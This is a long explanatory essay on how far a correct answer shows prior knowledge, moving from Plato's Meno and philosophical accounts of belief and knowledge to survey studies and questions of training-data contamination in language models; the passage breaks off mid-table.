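# Inferring What Someone Already Knew from a Correct Answer

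## Plato's demonstration and four ways to explain a correct answer

A correct answer is evidence that the person who gave it knows something. It is weaker evidence of what exactly they know, and weaker still of how long they have known it. They may have remembered the answer, worked it out on the spot, taken it from the wording of the question, or guessed. Teachers, examiners and memory psychologists face this problem all the time. It has recently become a practical problem with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When a model solves a hard problem, people disagree over whether it had encountered the solution before.

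The classic case comes from Plato's *Meno* (Lamb's 1924 translation). Plato wrote the dialogue in about 385 BCE and set it in Athens in 402 BCE, according to *Plato*, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on it. During a conversation with Meno, a visitor from Thessaly, Socrates talks with an enslaved boy from Meno's household who has had no lessons in geometry. By the end of their exchange, the boy has correctly picked out the line on which to build a square with twice the area of a given square. Socrates insists that he taught the boy nothing, and concludes that the boy had the answer in him all along.

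### The problem behind the demonstration

Up to that point the conversation has been about virtue. Meno has offered three definitions, Socrates has refuted all three, and Meno complains that Socrates is like the torpedo, a flat sea-fish that numbs whoever touches it. Meno then objects by asking three questions. How will Socrates look for a thing when he does not know at all what it is? Which of the many things he does not know will he choose to search for? And if he did happen to find it, how would he know that this was the thing he had not known?

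Socrates turns Meno's questions into a dilemma: a person cannot inquire into what he knows, because he has no need to, or into what he does not know, because he does not know what to inquire about. Philosophers now call this Meno's paradox. The restatement is tidier than the original, but it omits Meno's question about how one would recognise the answer.

How serious the paradox is depends on the kind of knowledge it concerns. Ebrey (2014), in *Meno's Paradox in Context*, argues that it targets knowledge based on explanatory definitions of the kind Socrates has been demanding all along. On this reading, Meno turns Socrates' own strict standards against him, since under those standards one can neither propose a definition nor recognise the right one. Fine (2014), in *The Possibility of Inquiry*, asks whether an inquirer needs knowledge to begin, or whether some other condition would do. If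 something less than knowledge is enough, the dilemma does not rule out inquiry.

Socrates first replies with a story he has heard from priests and priestesses. They say the soul is immortal, has lived many lives and has seen everything in this world and the one below, so it has already learned everything. On this account, what people call learning is really recollection. Because everything in nature is related, a soul that remembers one thing can find the rest if it has the courage to keep searching.

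Meno asks Socrates to teach him that learning is recollection. Socrates has just denied that there is any teaching, so he recognizes the request as a trap and offers a demonstration instead. He tells Meno to watch whether the boy is recollecting or learning from him. In modern terms, Meno must distinguish elicitation, which is getting an answerer to show knowledge or ability it already has, from teaching, which is giving an answerer content or ability it did not have.

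### The square in the sand

The only qualification Socrates asks about is whether the boy speaks Greek. He assumes the boy can add, as Lee Perlman remarks in the notes to his translation of Plato's *Meno*.

Socrates draws a square with two-foot sides and asks the boy for its area. He more or less gives the method along with the question. If one side were two feet and the other only one, he says, the area would be two feet taken once, but since both sides are two feet, it must be twice two. The boy counts and says four. He agrees that a figure of the same shape but twice the size would have an area of eight feet. When Socrates asks how long its side would be, the boy answers, "Clearly, Socrates, double."

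So Socrates doubles the line to four feet and completes the square on it. The new square contains four of the original squares, so its area is sixteen feet, but they wanted only twice the original area. The side they want must be longer than two feet and shorter than four. The boy tries three, but that gives an area of nine feet, and they wanted eight. Socrates asks again, adding that the boy can show the line if he would rather not calculate, and the boy swears that he does not know.

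Socrates breaks off here to ask Meno whether the numbing has done any harm. At the start, the boy did not know the line but was confident that he did. He still does not know it, but he no longer thinks he does, so he now has a reason to look for it.

Then Socrates makes a new drawing. He joins four squares, each of four square feet, into a large one of sixteen, and draws a line from corner to corner across each of the four so that the lines form a tilted figure in the middle. He asks how big this figure is, and the boy says, "I do not understand." Socrates then asks simpler questions. Each line cuts its square in half, and the boy answers that there are four of these halves in the middle figure and two in the original square. Four is twice two, so the middle figure has an area of eight square feet. When Socrates asks which line it is drawn from, the boy points to one of the corner-to-corner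 lines, and Socrates tells him that the professors call it the diagonal.

The answer is right. The diagonal of a square with side 2 cuts it into two triangles, each with an area of 2. The tilted figure consists of four such triangles, one from each small square, so its area is 4 × 2 = 8. It is a square because its sides are equal and two half right angles meet at each corner. Socrates gets the boy to agree that the sides are equal but never mentions the angles, which leaves a small gap in the proof because a rhombus also has four equal sides. The result holds for a square of any size, since Pythagoras' theorem gives *d*² = *s*² + *s*² = 2*s*² for a square with side *s* and diagonal *d*.

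The diagonal of a square with two-foot sides is √8 feet long, or about 2.83 feet. No fraction squared gives exactly 8, so the boy could never have found the length by trying fractions between two and three. He could answer only because Socrates let him show the diagonal instead of counting. Perlman thinks the remark giving him that permission may be the most significant in the dialogue.

The scene also partly answers Meno's worry about recognition. The boy does not know which line he is looking for, but he knows it must be the side of a square of eight feet, and he can count. He can therefore reject lines of four feet and three feet and accept the diagonal when he sees it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the lesson refutes the paradox, because the dilemma allows only for complete knowledge or pure ignorance and the boy is in neither state. That seems right for geometry.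 It is less clear how far the reply applies to virtue, because nobody in the dialogue can check a proposed answer about virtue in the way the boy can check a line by counting half-squares.

### From a correct answer to recollection

Socrates wants more from the scene than the possibility of inquiry. He wants recollection, and for that he needs an argument. Haslanger, in *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, a handout for a philosophy course at MIT, reconstructs it. Slightly shortened, it runs like this:

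1. At the start the boy did not know that the double square stands on the diagonal. He had never studied geometry, and his first answers were wrong.
2. He answered from his own opinions. Nobody told him what to say.
3. He reached the correct answer, and he either knows it or could come to know it through further questioning.
4. If he has this knowledge, he either acquired it at some time or always had it.
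5. Suppose he acquired it. He did not get it from Socrates in this conversation (by 2) or from anyone earlier in his life (by 1), so he got it before he was born and then forgot it.
6. Suppose he always had it. Then too he must have forgotten it, since he could not produce it when Socrates first asked.
7. Finding in oneself knowledge that one had forgotten is recollecting.
8. So, either way, the boy recollected.

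Haslanger thinks the argument is especially weak at two points. Socrates assumes that anyone who finds knowledge within himself is recollecting it, and when he considers the times at which the boy might have acquired the knowledge, he leaves out the conversation itself. The boy may have reached the answer then by reasoning from beliefs he already had, so it could be new to him even though nobody told him. In that case, the conclusion does not follow even if Plato accurately reports everything that Socrates and Meno observed.

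If the boy learned the theorem in an earlier life, he had to learn it somehow, and Meno's paradox applies to that inquiry too. Plato may have seen this problem. Perlman points out that by the end Socrates has stopped describing the soul as having learned these things on some occasion and instead describes it as being in a state of "having learned" throughout all time, which leaves no moment at which the learning happened. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets the same phrase as the beginning of a theory of innate ideas. It also states flatly that the lesson does not show anyone being reminded of something from a previous life, which is hard to dispute.

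The only evidence that nobody had taught the boy is Meno's word. Socrates asks Meno because the boy grew up in his house, and Meno replies that no one ever taught him. That may rule out geometry lessons, but it doesn't rule out the boy having learned to count, halve, and tell a square from an oblong. He could plainly do all of these already, and the answer follows from them.

### True opinion and knowledge

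When the boy finds the diagonal, Socrates credits him with true opinion but not yet with knowledge, which is a weaker claim than his talk of recollection might suggest. He and Meno agree that the boy did not know, but that he had true opinions in him, which have only just been "stirred up in him, like a dream". Socrates predicts that the boy would reach knowledge, understanding the matter as exactly as anyone, if somebody asked him the same questions repeatedly and in various forms.

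A few lines later Socrates refers to the knowledge that the boy "now has", and the argument for recollection depends on that stronger wording. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that Socrates infers innate knowledge from the lesson in one place and innate beliefs in another, and that near the end he and Meno agree that people have neither by nature.

Socrates later explains the difference between knowledge and true opinion using the road to Larisa, a town in Thessaly. One man knows the road. Another has never been there and does not really know the way, but has the right opinion about it. Plato has Socrates say that they are equally good guides. Knowledge differs from true opinion in that it lasts. True opinions are like the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which ran away unless somebody fastened them. In Lamb's translation, "causal reasoning" fastens an opinion.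 In the plainer translation in Haslanger's *Text Analysis Presentation*, one ties true beliefs down by giving "an account of the reason why". Socrates adds that this tying down is recollection. This is awkward because he earlier used the same word for what the boy was doing while answering, and scholars still disagree about which stage he means.

The Larisa example shows that a single success is not enough to infer knowledge. A traveller who arrives safely can't tell from that which of the two guides he hired. Socrates says one could tell them apart by asking the question again in other forms and by asking for the reason. He does neither with the boy, who returns to Meno's attendants and does not appear again in the dialogue.

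Plato also has Socrates admit that he cannot confidently assert most of what he has said in support of the theory. But Socrates will fight for the practical claim that people who believe they ought to look for what they do not know will be better and braver than people who believe that looking is useless. And he says that the distinction between right opinion and knowledge is one of the few things he knows.

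### Four explanations

Apart from the question of the immortal soul, the boy's final answer is an ordinary puzzle. He could have come to point at the right line in four ways.

The boy could have guessed by elimination. When Socrates asks which line the figure comes from, the last drawing contains lines of three lengths: two feet, four feet and the diagonal. The boy has already seen the two-foot line give an area of four and the four-foot line give sixteen. He could have pointed to the remaining kind of line without following any of the argument about the halves.

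Socrates could have supplied the answer, since he drew the diagonals before the boy had mentioned them. In Lamb's translation the boy replies eighteen times between the start of the fresh drawing and the end of the lesson. Eleven of the replies are some form of "yes", five are small numbers, one says that he does not understand, and in only one does he pick anything out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that Socrates asks leading questions and at one point shows the boy the answer in the form of a question. Haslanger sets out possible responses to this objection. Socrates offered options without saying which to accept, and the boy judged each of them for himself. Two people who were both ignorant of the solution could have had much the same conversation, or one person could have had it alone in thought. These are fair points, but they show only that somebody could get the answer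 without an authority, not that this boy did. Researchers have since repeated the dialogue with living people to see what effect the questions have.

The third possibility is recall, which means retrieving something that was in the answerer's memory before anyone asked. Socrates has an exotic version of this explanation, but there is also an everyday one. The boy might once have watched a builder lay out a courtyard by its diagonal, and the drawing might have reminded him of it.

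Or he could have worked out the answer by reasoning from other knowledge, without having had it stored. He knew what half of a square was and could count to eight, which was all he needed once he had the drawing.

Under all four explanations, the boy ends by pointing at the diagonal and saying "from this", so his final answer does not distinguish between them. Evidence for one over another has to come from what he said along the way, what he had encountered before, or how he would do on a different square the next day.

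The boy's wrong answers are the best evidence of this kind that Plato provides. They count against simple recall, because a boy with the theorem ready in memory would hardly have said four feet and then three. They are still compatible with Socrates' theory, because Socrates says that the boy had forgotten, and someone who has forgotten an answer can make any number of mistakes. This is more a weakness in the theory than a strength. If right answers show that the boy is recollecting and wrong answers show that he has not recollected yet, nothing he could have said would have counted against the theory.

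Real cases also mix the explanations. Someone who multiplies 17 by 6 in his head may recall that ten sixes are sixty and seven sixes are forty-two, and work out the sum. An examination candidate may recall a formula, work out a number and guess its sign. On the most natural reading of the boy's performance, Socrates supplied the line, the boy recalled that twice two is four, and he worked out, with a good deal of help, that the figure in the middle had eight feet. Asking which of the four explanations is true of the whole answer will then get a muddled reply, so it is better to ask about each part separately.

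### Some facts about language models

The same explanations apply to machines. A language model takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. To write an answer, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. What it computes depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets and that hold whatever the model has learned. A large model has many billions of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous quantity of writing, as an automatic procedure keeps adjusting the weights to make the words that actually came next more probable. A date in history and a method for long division both end up in the weights this way, but not as entries that somebody could look up, which is a large part of why it is hard to tell what a model already knew.

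Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, which changes the weights again. Developers use the wider term post-training for what they do to a model after its initial training. The second International AI Safety Report, as quoted in barnoldlaw's *AI Safety* (2026), attributes improvements in capability increasingly to such techniques, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as refinements of models for specific tasks. Fine-tuning makes "already" ambiguous, because a model may have had a piece of knowledge before the question but not before the fine-tuning.

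The prompt is the text that a user, or a program acting for the user, gives to the model. It adds content without changing the model's weights, and a hint in it can help the model as the diagonal in the sand helped the boy. When a system searches the web before answering, the pages it finds also become part of the input.

Models usually choose each next word with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers, called sampled answers, on different runs. One correct answer in a hundred samples is very different evidence from a hundred correct answers in a hundred, but someone who sees only one correct answer cannot tell which set it came from.

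Many current models also write a reasoning trace, text that a model produces for itself before its final answer. Everything in the trace becomes input for the words that follow, so a model can solve a long problem in steps when it would fail if it had to answer at once. A trace can look like the working behind an answer even if the model reached that answer another way, just as a student who remembers a result can write a plausible derivation backwards from it.

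A model can recall an answer stored in its weights, work it out from other things stored there, take it from the prompt, or guess it through a lucky sample. Meno knew the boy and could say that nobody had taught him the answer. Nobody can vouch for a model in the same way, because no one person has read its training data. The worry is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in that data. When researchers gave ChatGPT the problem of doubling the square, its solution had been circulating for more than two thousand years.

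### The order of the checks

Judging a case like this starts with deciding what "already knew" means. Suppose the boy worked out the answer by counting and halving. If knowing something requires having stored it, he did not know the answer beforehand. If people also know what follows from the things they know, perhaps he did. That would be implicit knowledge, which others credit to an answerer who has not stated the content and may never have considered it. No experiment can decide between these meanings, so two people who choose differently will still disagree when they have all the evidence.

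The next explanation to check is luck, because a lucky answer has no source to trace. The questions should be checked after that, since their wording, hints or drawings may have given away some of the answer. Only the part that neither luck nor the questions explain came from the answerer, and only then does it make sense to ask whether the answerer recalled that part or worked it out.

The last explanation is help given after a first failure. The help may be a lesson, more questions or, for a model, some fine-tuning, and it may have either drawn out existing knowledge or added new knowledge. The boy had failed twice and given up before Socrates drew the diagonals.

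## Deciding what "already knew" means

Whether the boy already knew the answer depends partly on what "knew" means, and no further evidence about him can settle that.

Four meanings are worth separating. From strict to loose, an answerer already knew something if:

1. the content itself was in their memory, or in a model's weights, before the question (the storage standard);
2. the content was there, or it follows by an obvious step from content that was (the obvious-step standard);
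3. they were disposed to give the answer readily, by whatever mechanism (the readiness standard);
4. they were able to work the answer out (the capacity standard).

### What speaks for each standard

The most natural idea is that already knowing something means having it stored in memory. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, thinks about other things for several days, and then mentions it to a ten-year-old daughter while they watch a video about molluscs. Presumably the reading left something in memory and the video brought it back. Philosophers call this the representational view of belief, because it requires a believer to have something in the mind that represents the content. According to the entry, most philosophers of mind now accept the bulk of this view. In Jerry Fodor's version, the most literal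 one, beliefs are sentences in an internal language of thought. For anyone asking about prior knowledge, the great advantage of the storage standard is that it makes "already" a matter of timing. The content either was or wasn't there before the question, and if it was, something must have put it there.

People seem to know far more than they could have stored. Someone who knows that there are eight planets seems to know that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on, but nobody has an endless list of such facts in memory. It is also unclear what counts as storing "the content itself". Some philosophers think that the mind represents things more like a map than like a list of sentences. A road map with a hundred towns on it fixes 4,950 distances between pairs of towns without listing any of them. One could say either that the map's owner has stored the distance between two particular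 towns or that they haven't, and the weights of a language model raise the same difficulty.

A person may also be unable to produce something they have stored. Psychologists ask people to memorise pairs of words, such as bird and truck. Two weeks later, those people may be unable to supply the second word when they hear the first. If they relearn the old pairs faster than they first learned them, something has stayed in memory. Psychologists call this implicit memory. It differs from implicit knowledge as this report uses the term, because a person can have implicit knowledge of something they have never encountered.

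The obvious-step standard is the usual solution to the problem of the planets. Under it, a person who explicitly believes that there are eight planets implicitly believes that there are fewer than nine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Daniel Dennett with the suggestion that an implicit belief is one its owner could quickly derive from an explicit one. This fits how people talk, since it would be odd to tell someone that he had no idea until a moment ago that there were fewer than eleven planets. But there is no sharp line between quick and slow, so two people who accept the standard can still disagree about whether a ten-second derivation qualifies.

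Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look inside the answerer at all. Imagine that an alien called Rudolfo becomes a tax lawyer and follows American football. Nobody knows what is in his head, but it still seems natural to say he believes a field goal is worth three points, because he does and says everything that a person with that belief would. The readiness standard is based on this idea, which *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) develops in detail. On this account, to believe that there is beer in the fridge is to match a cluster of dispositions that people associate with that belief. They include telling a thirsty guest about the beer, going to the fridge when you want one, concluding that there is beer in the house, and feeling surprised if the fridge is empty. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. If someone has most of them but lacks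 a few, there may be no clear answer to whether he believes it.

The readiness standard makes a correct answer rather weak evidence, because answering correctly is only one of many things a believer is disposed to do. It also covers cases that no storage-based standard can. Dennett and Fodor discussed a chess program that almost always tries to bring its queen out early, although nobody wrote that rule into it and the rule can't be quickly inferred from anything in it. The habit emerges from everything else in the program. This doesn't settle whether the program believes anything, but someone who looked for the rule in its code and didn't find it would misjudge how it plays.

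The capacity standard is the loosest, and it has few defenders as a general account of knowledge, but people use it routinely. An examiner gives full marks to a candidate who forgets a formula and derives it from first principles, and an engineer who needs a figure does not care whether her colleague remembers it or calculates it. The standard does not distinguish someone who already had an answer from someone who was able to work it out, so it cannot settle a dispute over whether a person or a model had met a solution before.

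### Three test cases

Dennett asked about someone who has never considered whether zebras in the wild wear overcoats. When asked, she immediately says that they do not. She very probably had no sentence about zebras and overcoats in memory. She knew some general things about wild animals and clothing, and she gets the answer from them so quickly that she does not notice any reasoning. She already knew the answer by every standard except the storage standard.

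The results for the boy are almost the opposite. He had not stored the answer unless he had seen the construction somewhere. It did not follow by any step that was obvious to him, since he first tried sides of four feet and three feet. He was certainly not ready to give it. He meets only the capacity standard, and only if a capacity that needed a new drawing and a string of questions counts as his own.

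The third case is a person who can multiply 61 by 53 in her head almost at once. Sixty 53s are 3,180, and one more makes 3,233. If she is asked on another day for the prime factors of 3,233 (the primes that multiply to give it), she has to search, even though the answer rests on the same fact, that 61 times 53 is 3,233. The obvious method is to try dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and she will fail fifteen times before she reaches 53.

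| Did the answerer already know it? | Storage | Obvious step | Readiness | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild zebras do not wear overcoats | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The double square stands on the diagonal (the boy) | No, unless he had seen it before | No | No | Yes, if help is allowed |
| 61 × 53 = 3,233 | No | Yes, for a quick calculator | Yes | Yes |
| The prime factors of 3,233 are 53 and 61 | No | No | No | Yes |

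In these cases, anyone who meets a stricter standard also meets the looser ones, but that isn't always true. The chess program readily shows a habit that doesn't follow from anything it has stored, and someone with a temporary memory block has stored an answer but can't readily give it.

### Logical omniscience and the cost of working things out

Both facts about 3,233 follow from the rules of arithmetic, which the person knows. If people know everything that follows from what they know, she already knew the factors, along with every theorem anyone will ever prove from those rules. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

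It arises almost automatically in the standard logic of knowledge, which represents what a person knows by the set of possible worlds, or ways things might be, that her knowledge does not rule out. She knows a proposition *p* when *p* is true in every world in the set. If *p* implies *q*, then *q* is also true in every world in the set, so she knows *q* too, however long the proof from *p* to *q* is. The problem is worst for mathematical truths. They are true in every possible world, so the logic implies that everyone knows all of them, including people who have never heard of them.

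Theories that identify what a person believes with the set of worlds in which the belief is true have a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these theories give the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 the same content as the belief that the cosine of 0 is 1, so nobody could hold one without the other. Robert Stalnaker, who defends the theory, replies that mathematical beliefs are really about sentences. A person can believe that the sentence "1 + 1 = 2" expresses a truth and have no view about the sentence "the cosine of 0 is 1". His reply allows that she may not know the factors of 3,233, since the multiplication and the factorisation are different sentences, but it does not explain why she finds one easy and the other hard.

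The difference is in the amount of work, which suggests drawing the line by how much computation an answer takes. On this proposal, people know what they can derive from their knowledge within some modest number of steps, and the rest is something they could find out. With four-digit numbers the difference is small enough to seem a matter of patience, but it grows very fast. Multiplying two hundred-digit primes by the school method takes 10,000 single-digit multiplications, which is tedious but possible. Recovering the two primes from their product by trial division would mean trying more than 10⁹⁶ smaller primes first. Better methods exist, but on ordinary computers they too become impractical as the numbers get longer. It seems plainly wrong to say that someone who has the product already knows its factors, and the amount of computation required gives a reason not to say it.

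The proposal improves on "swiftly derivable" because one can count steps. But somebody still has to choose the limit, and factorising a number has no single step count, because the count depends on who is answering and what method they use. A person who notices that 3,233 is 57² − 4² can write it as (57 − 4) × (57 + 4) and find the factors in a moment. A phone with the right software can find them faster than anyone can read the question.

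The proof that the boy followed is very short, so measured by its number of steps, his answer took little effort. But he had no idea where to look for the proof until Socrates drew the lines, and he might have spent the afternoon trying fractions. Any sensible version of the proposal has to count the effort of finding a derivation, not just of following it. Otherwise, it would credit students with every proof they can understand when a teacher writes it on the board.

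The right standard depends on what someone wants to know. If the dispute is over whether a model's training data contained a solution, only storage matters. If it is over whether to rely on the model for similar problems in the future, the capacity to solve them with reasonable effort is enough. It is a mistake to establish prior knowledge by a loose standard and then draw a conclusion that needs a strict one. Socrates more or less did this when he drew conclusions about the history of the boy's soul from the boy's success.

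### From recollection to veined marble

Scholars of the *Meno* disagree about how much Socrates meant to credit the boy with. Dominic Scott takes the talk of knowledge inside the boy literally, as latent knowledge he had before anyone asked. Gregory Vlastos took recollection to cover any advance in understanding made by seeing how one thing follows from another, so the capacity standard applies to the boy. Fine denies that the boy had knowledge beforehand, and thinks the theory of recollection explains why people who inquire tend to favour their true beliefs over their false ones.

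In *Inquiry in Plato's Meno*, Waggle says that either the boy had his opinions all along and the questions made him aware of them, or they were merely opinions he could form because he spoke Greek. Waggle prefers a weak reading, on which the lesson shows only that belief can guide an inquiry when knowledge is missing. When Socrates declines to insist on the rest of his argument, Waggle thinks he is backing away from the claim that the opinions were already in the boy. Waggle also objects to the literal story, in which a soul collects knowledge over many lives. If that were true, a soul in its twentieth life ought to recollect more than a soul in its first, or do so faster, and nothing in the dialogue suggests that it does.

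The weak reading is easier to believe, but the boy must have brought more to the lesson than the ability to speak Greek. Knowing Greek let him answer wrongly that the side was four feet long just as well as it let him pick the diagonal. To explain why he ended up with the true opinion, we also have to assume that he could at least count, halve, and notice when a figure came out too large.

Aristotle took up the dilemma at the start of his treatise on scientific proof. A student knows that the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles. He then sees a figure drawn inside a semicircle and realises that it is a triangle. Aristotle says that, in one sense, the student knew beforehand that this figure's angles add up to two right angles. He knew it universally, because he knew it of all triangles, but he did not know it without qualification, because he did not know that this triangle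 existed.

Aristotle also rejected a solution that others had offered. Someone claims to know that every pair is even, and a questioner then produces a pair he had never heard of. To avoid admitting that he both knew and did not know that this pair was even, he might claim only that every pair *he knows to be a pair* is even. Aristotle answered that nobody proves or uses premises of that form. The proof was about all pairs, so the knowledge is about all pairs too.

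Aristotle uses the same example in *Prior Analytics* to criticize the theory of recollection. He argues that nobody knows the particular case beforehand. People come to know it as somebody leads them to see the general principle, in something like an act of recognition. So a person can genuinely feel that they knew a particular thing all along even when it is new to them.

This is useful because it separates what the student brought, the theorem, from what he received, the sight of the figure. He could not have worked out from the theorem alone that there was a triangle in that semicircle, so the obvious-step standard has to specify which facts the answerer had available when taking the step. The boy started with much less than Aristotle's student. He knew how to count and halve but had no theorem about diagonals to apply, and he was given the drawing.

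In the late seventeenth century, the English philosopher John Locke objected to using the capacity standard to defend innate knowledge. His opponents held that certain truths are imprinted on the mind from birth. Since children plainly do not know these truths, the defenders then claimed only that the mind is capable of knowing them. Locke replied that by this standard every truth anyone comes to know is innate, and so are the many truths a person could have learned but never did. He concluded that the doctrine amounted to no more than a very improper way of speaking.

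The objection also holds without the word "innate". If being able to work something out counts as already knowing it, then nobody ever learns anything by reasoning, and a mathematician who proves a theorem after ten years has learned nothing she didn't know at the start. Anyone who says that an answerer already knew more than they had stored has to explain what distinguishes the cases they include.

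In *New Essays*, Leibniz replies to Locke through a dialogue in which one speaker presents Locke's views and another presents Leibniz's. He agrees that a "naked faculty", the mere possibility of understanding a truth, is not enough for that truth to be in the mind already. He says people have a disposition towards certain truths, a "preformation" that makes it possible to draw them out of the soul. He compares the mind to a block of marble. A sculptor can carve any figure from a plain block, so it makes no sense to say a statue of Hercules was already in it. But if veins in the block mark out the shape of Hercules rather than other shapes, then Hercules is in a way already there, even though someone must still work to uncover the veins and polish them.

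This does answer Locke, since it gives a reason for counting some capacities and leaving out others. But it gives no way to find out which blocks have veins. A finished Hercules may look much the same whether the marble was veined or plain, and the sculptor's word is poor evidence. Better evidence would be how much work the statue took, whether the stone resisted other figures, and whether a clumsier sculptor would also have ended up with Hercules. People who judge answers need the same sort of evidence. If many questioners, asking in different ways, get the same result from an answerer with little effort, the result probably came more from the answerer than from the questioners.

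### Holding a belief and being ready to form one

Leibniz's word "disposition" covers two conditions that Robert Audi separated in a 1994 article. The first is a dispositional belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous. He hardly ever thinks about them, but he has formed the opinion and still holds it while he is asleep. The second is a disposition to believe, in which a person has no belief yet but would form one as soon as she considered the matter. Audi thought that philosophers who credit people with endless beliefs about planets and overcoats have mistaken the second condition for the first.

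On Audi's account, the woman who had never thought about zebras in overcoats did not believe anything about them until someone asked. She then formed the belief so quickly and easily that it felt like an old one. By Dennett's test of swift derivation, she would count as having believed it all along.

Someone who already holds a belief and someone who forms it when asked look nearly the same from the outside, because both give the right answer at once. A difference might show up in what they do when nobody asks, since a belief can come to mind or guide choices only once a person has formed it. But nobody's plans depend on whether zebras wear overcoats, so in that case there is no such behaviour to observe. This is one reason why the dispute has lasted so long, and why a quick and confident answer is weak evidence that its content was already in memory.

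The difference between holding a belief and being disposed to form it matters more when the belief has consequences. An inspector might ask a shopkeeper whether the fire door would open with those boxes in front of it, and he says at once that it would not. His quick answer is consistent with two possibilities. He may have already believed this last week, in which case he left the boxes there knowing that they blocked the door. Or he may only have been disposed to believe it, in which case he had failed to think about it, which is a different and usually lesser fault.

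### The unconfident examinee

In a well-known case that Colin Radford described in 1966, someone has stored the answer and gives it correctly but seems not to believe it. Jean, a student, is sure that he knows no English history. When someone asks him for dates, such as that of Queen Elizabeth I's death, he gets many of them right, though he feels that he is guessing. Surprised, he concludes that he must know some history after all. Radford thought that Jean had known, without believing it, that the queen died in 1603.

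Most philosophers hold that knowing something entails believing it, so they resisted Radford's conclusion. David Armstrong replied that the case was too unclear to test a theory, and Radford answered that it might be clear enough. The debate then made no further progress for some decades.

In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) surveyed people who had no theory to defend, passers-by on the campus of the University of Wisconsin at Madison. Each person read one story and answered one question about it. In a version of Radford's case, a student called Kate has studied hard for a history exam and recited the date of the queen's death to a friend a few hours earlier. At the last question, the teacher announces that one minute remains. Kate panics, can't recall the date, decides that she will have to guess, and writes "1603". Of the thirty people asked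 whether Kate knew that the queen died in 1603, 87% said that she did. When another thirty were asked whether she believed it, only 37% said that she did.

They did the same with four other stories:

| Story | Said the person knew | Said the person believed |
|---|---|---|
| A student panics and writes the right date | 87% | 37% |
| A film-goer, shaken by a horror film, shouts at a friend not to turn on the tap | 83% | 30% |
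| A professor treats athletes as less able, against her own evidence | 63% | 23% |
| A driver forgets about a closed bridge and takes his usual route | 67% | 50% |
| A husband refuses to accept that his wife is unfaithful | 87% | 67% |

The difference was statistically significant in the first three stories and overall, where 77% of people attributed knowledge and 41% attributed belief. When the researchers asked forty other people the question in the abstract, 21 said that someone can know something without believing it.

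A check by Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel weakens their result for Kate. They also asked a group whether Kate *thought* that the queen died in 1603, and 77% said yes, close to the figure for knowledge. They suspect that these people took "thought" to mean something like "guessed". That may be right, but then some of the people who wouldn't say she *believed* it may have taken "believed" to mean something like "felt sure". If so, they were denying that Kate was confident, and the story makes clear that she wasn't.

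Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, object that "believe" can mean either consciously endorsing a thought or having information available to the mind. Kate is in no state to endorse anything, but she has the date in memory, and that memory presumably guided her answer. Her panic hides the belief without removing it, just as careful packing keeps a glass from breaking when the parcel is dropped but leaves the glass fragile.

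They first gave the story of Kate to new people and asked each person both questions, which the earlier study had not done. Of 35 people, 18 said that she knew the answer but did not believe it, so the effect was real. They then reworded the belief question for 46 people, asking whether Kate still believed the answer and explaining that believing here meant having the date somewhere in her mind, whether or not she could get at it. This time 28 people, or 61%, said that she both knew and believed it, and only nine said that she knew it without believing it.

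The new wording nearly gives away the answer, because it defines believing as having the information in mind, and everyone who has read the story knows that Kate had it in mind. Rose and Schaffer saw this problem and tried a subtler method. They added a second student, Dave, who had studied as much as Kate and was sleeping through the exam. People first said whether Dave believed that the queen died in 1603, and 83% said that he did, although a sleeping person consciously endorses nothing. With that use of the word fresh in their minds, they then judged Kate. The largest group, 25 of 53, ascribed both knowledge and belief to her, and ten ascribed knowledge alone. Without anyone redefining the word for them, the share who credited Kate with knowledge but no belief had dropped from about half to about a fifth.

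Rose and Schaffer suspected that the professor's case had a different explanation, which was that people were eager to say she knew better because they disapproved of her. So they wrote a story about a professor who is merely absent-minded. He thinks on reflection that it is Saturday but acts as if it were Wednesday. The share of people who attributed knowledge to the professor fell from 76% to 51%, and the share who attributed belief rose from 19% to 40%.

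These experiments suggest that Kate fairly clearly knows the answer, but that the meaning of "believe" shifts. The debate remains open. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four more studies and argues that philosophers should stop treating "knowledge entails belief" as the default view.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel also offer a theory, which develops a remark by Gilbert Ryle. On this theory, knowing something is having a capacity to get it right, and believing it is having a tendency to act and think accordingly. Kate has the capacity but briefly lacks the tendency. Their "capacity" is much narrower than the one in the capacity standard, because they compare it to having the information stored somewhere and available for use. The boy would therefore not count as already knowing the theorem about the diagonal.

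Kate felt that she was guessing, but both sides agree that she knew the date, so an answerer's own report of guessing doesn't settle whether the answer was a guess. However, both sides rely on the author's assurance that Kate had learned the date, which a real examiner would not have. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel say the story has to be filled out so that she wrote "1603" because of what she had learned earlier. Without that detail, a panicking student who writes the right date may simply have been lucky.

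### Definitions of knowledge for language models

Researchers who study language models often say that a model "knows" a fact when it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But the same model may answer Berlin to one wording and Hamburg to another. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy, worked out what each would require of a model, and asked philosophers and computer scientists which they accepted. The 105 respondents, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists, rated each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, 4 and 5 count as agreement and 1 and 2 as disagreement.

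| A model knows a true statement if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| it believes the statement, with everything that follows from it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| it believes the statement and there is a justification for it | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| the statement is in its "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
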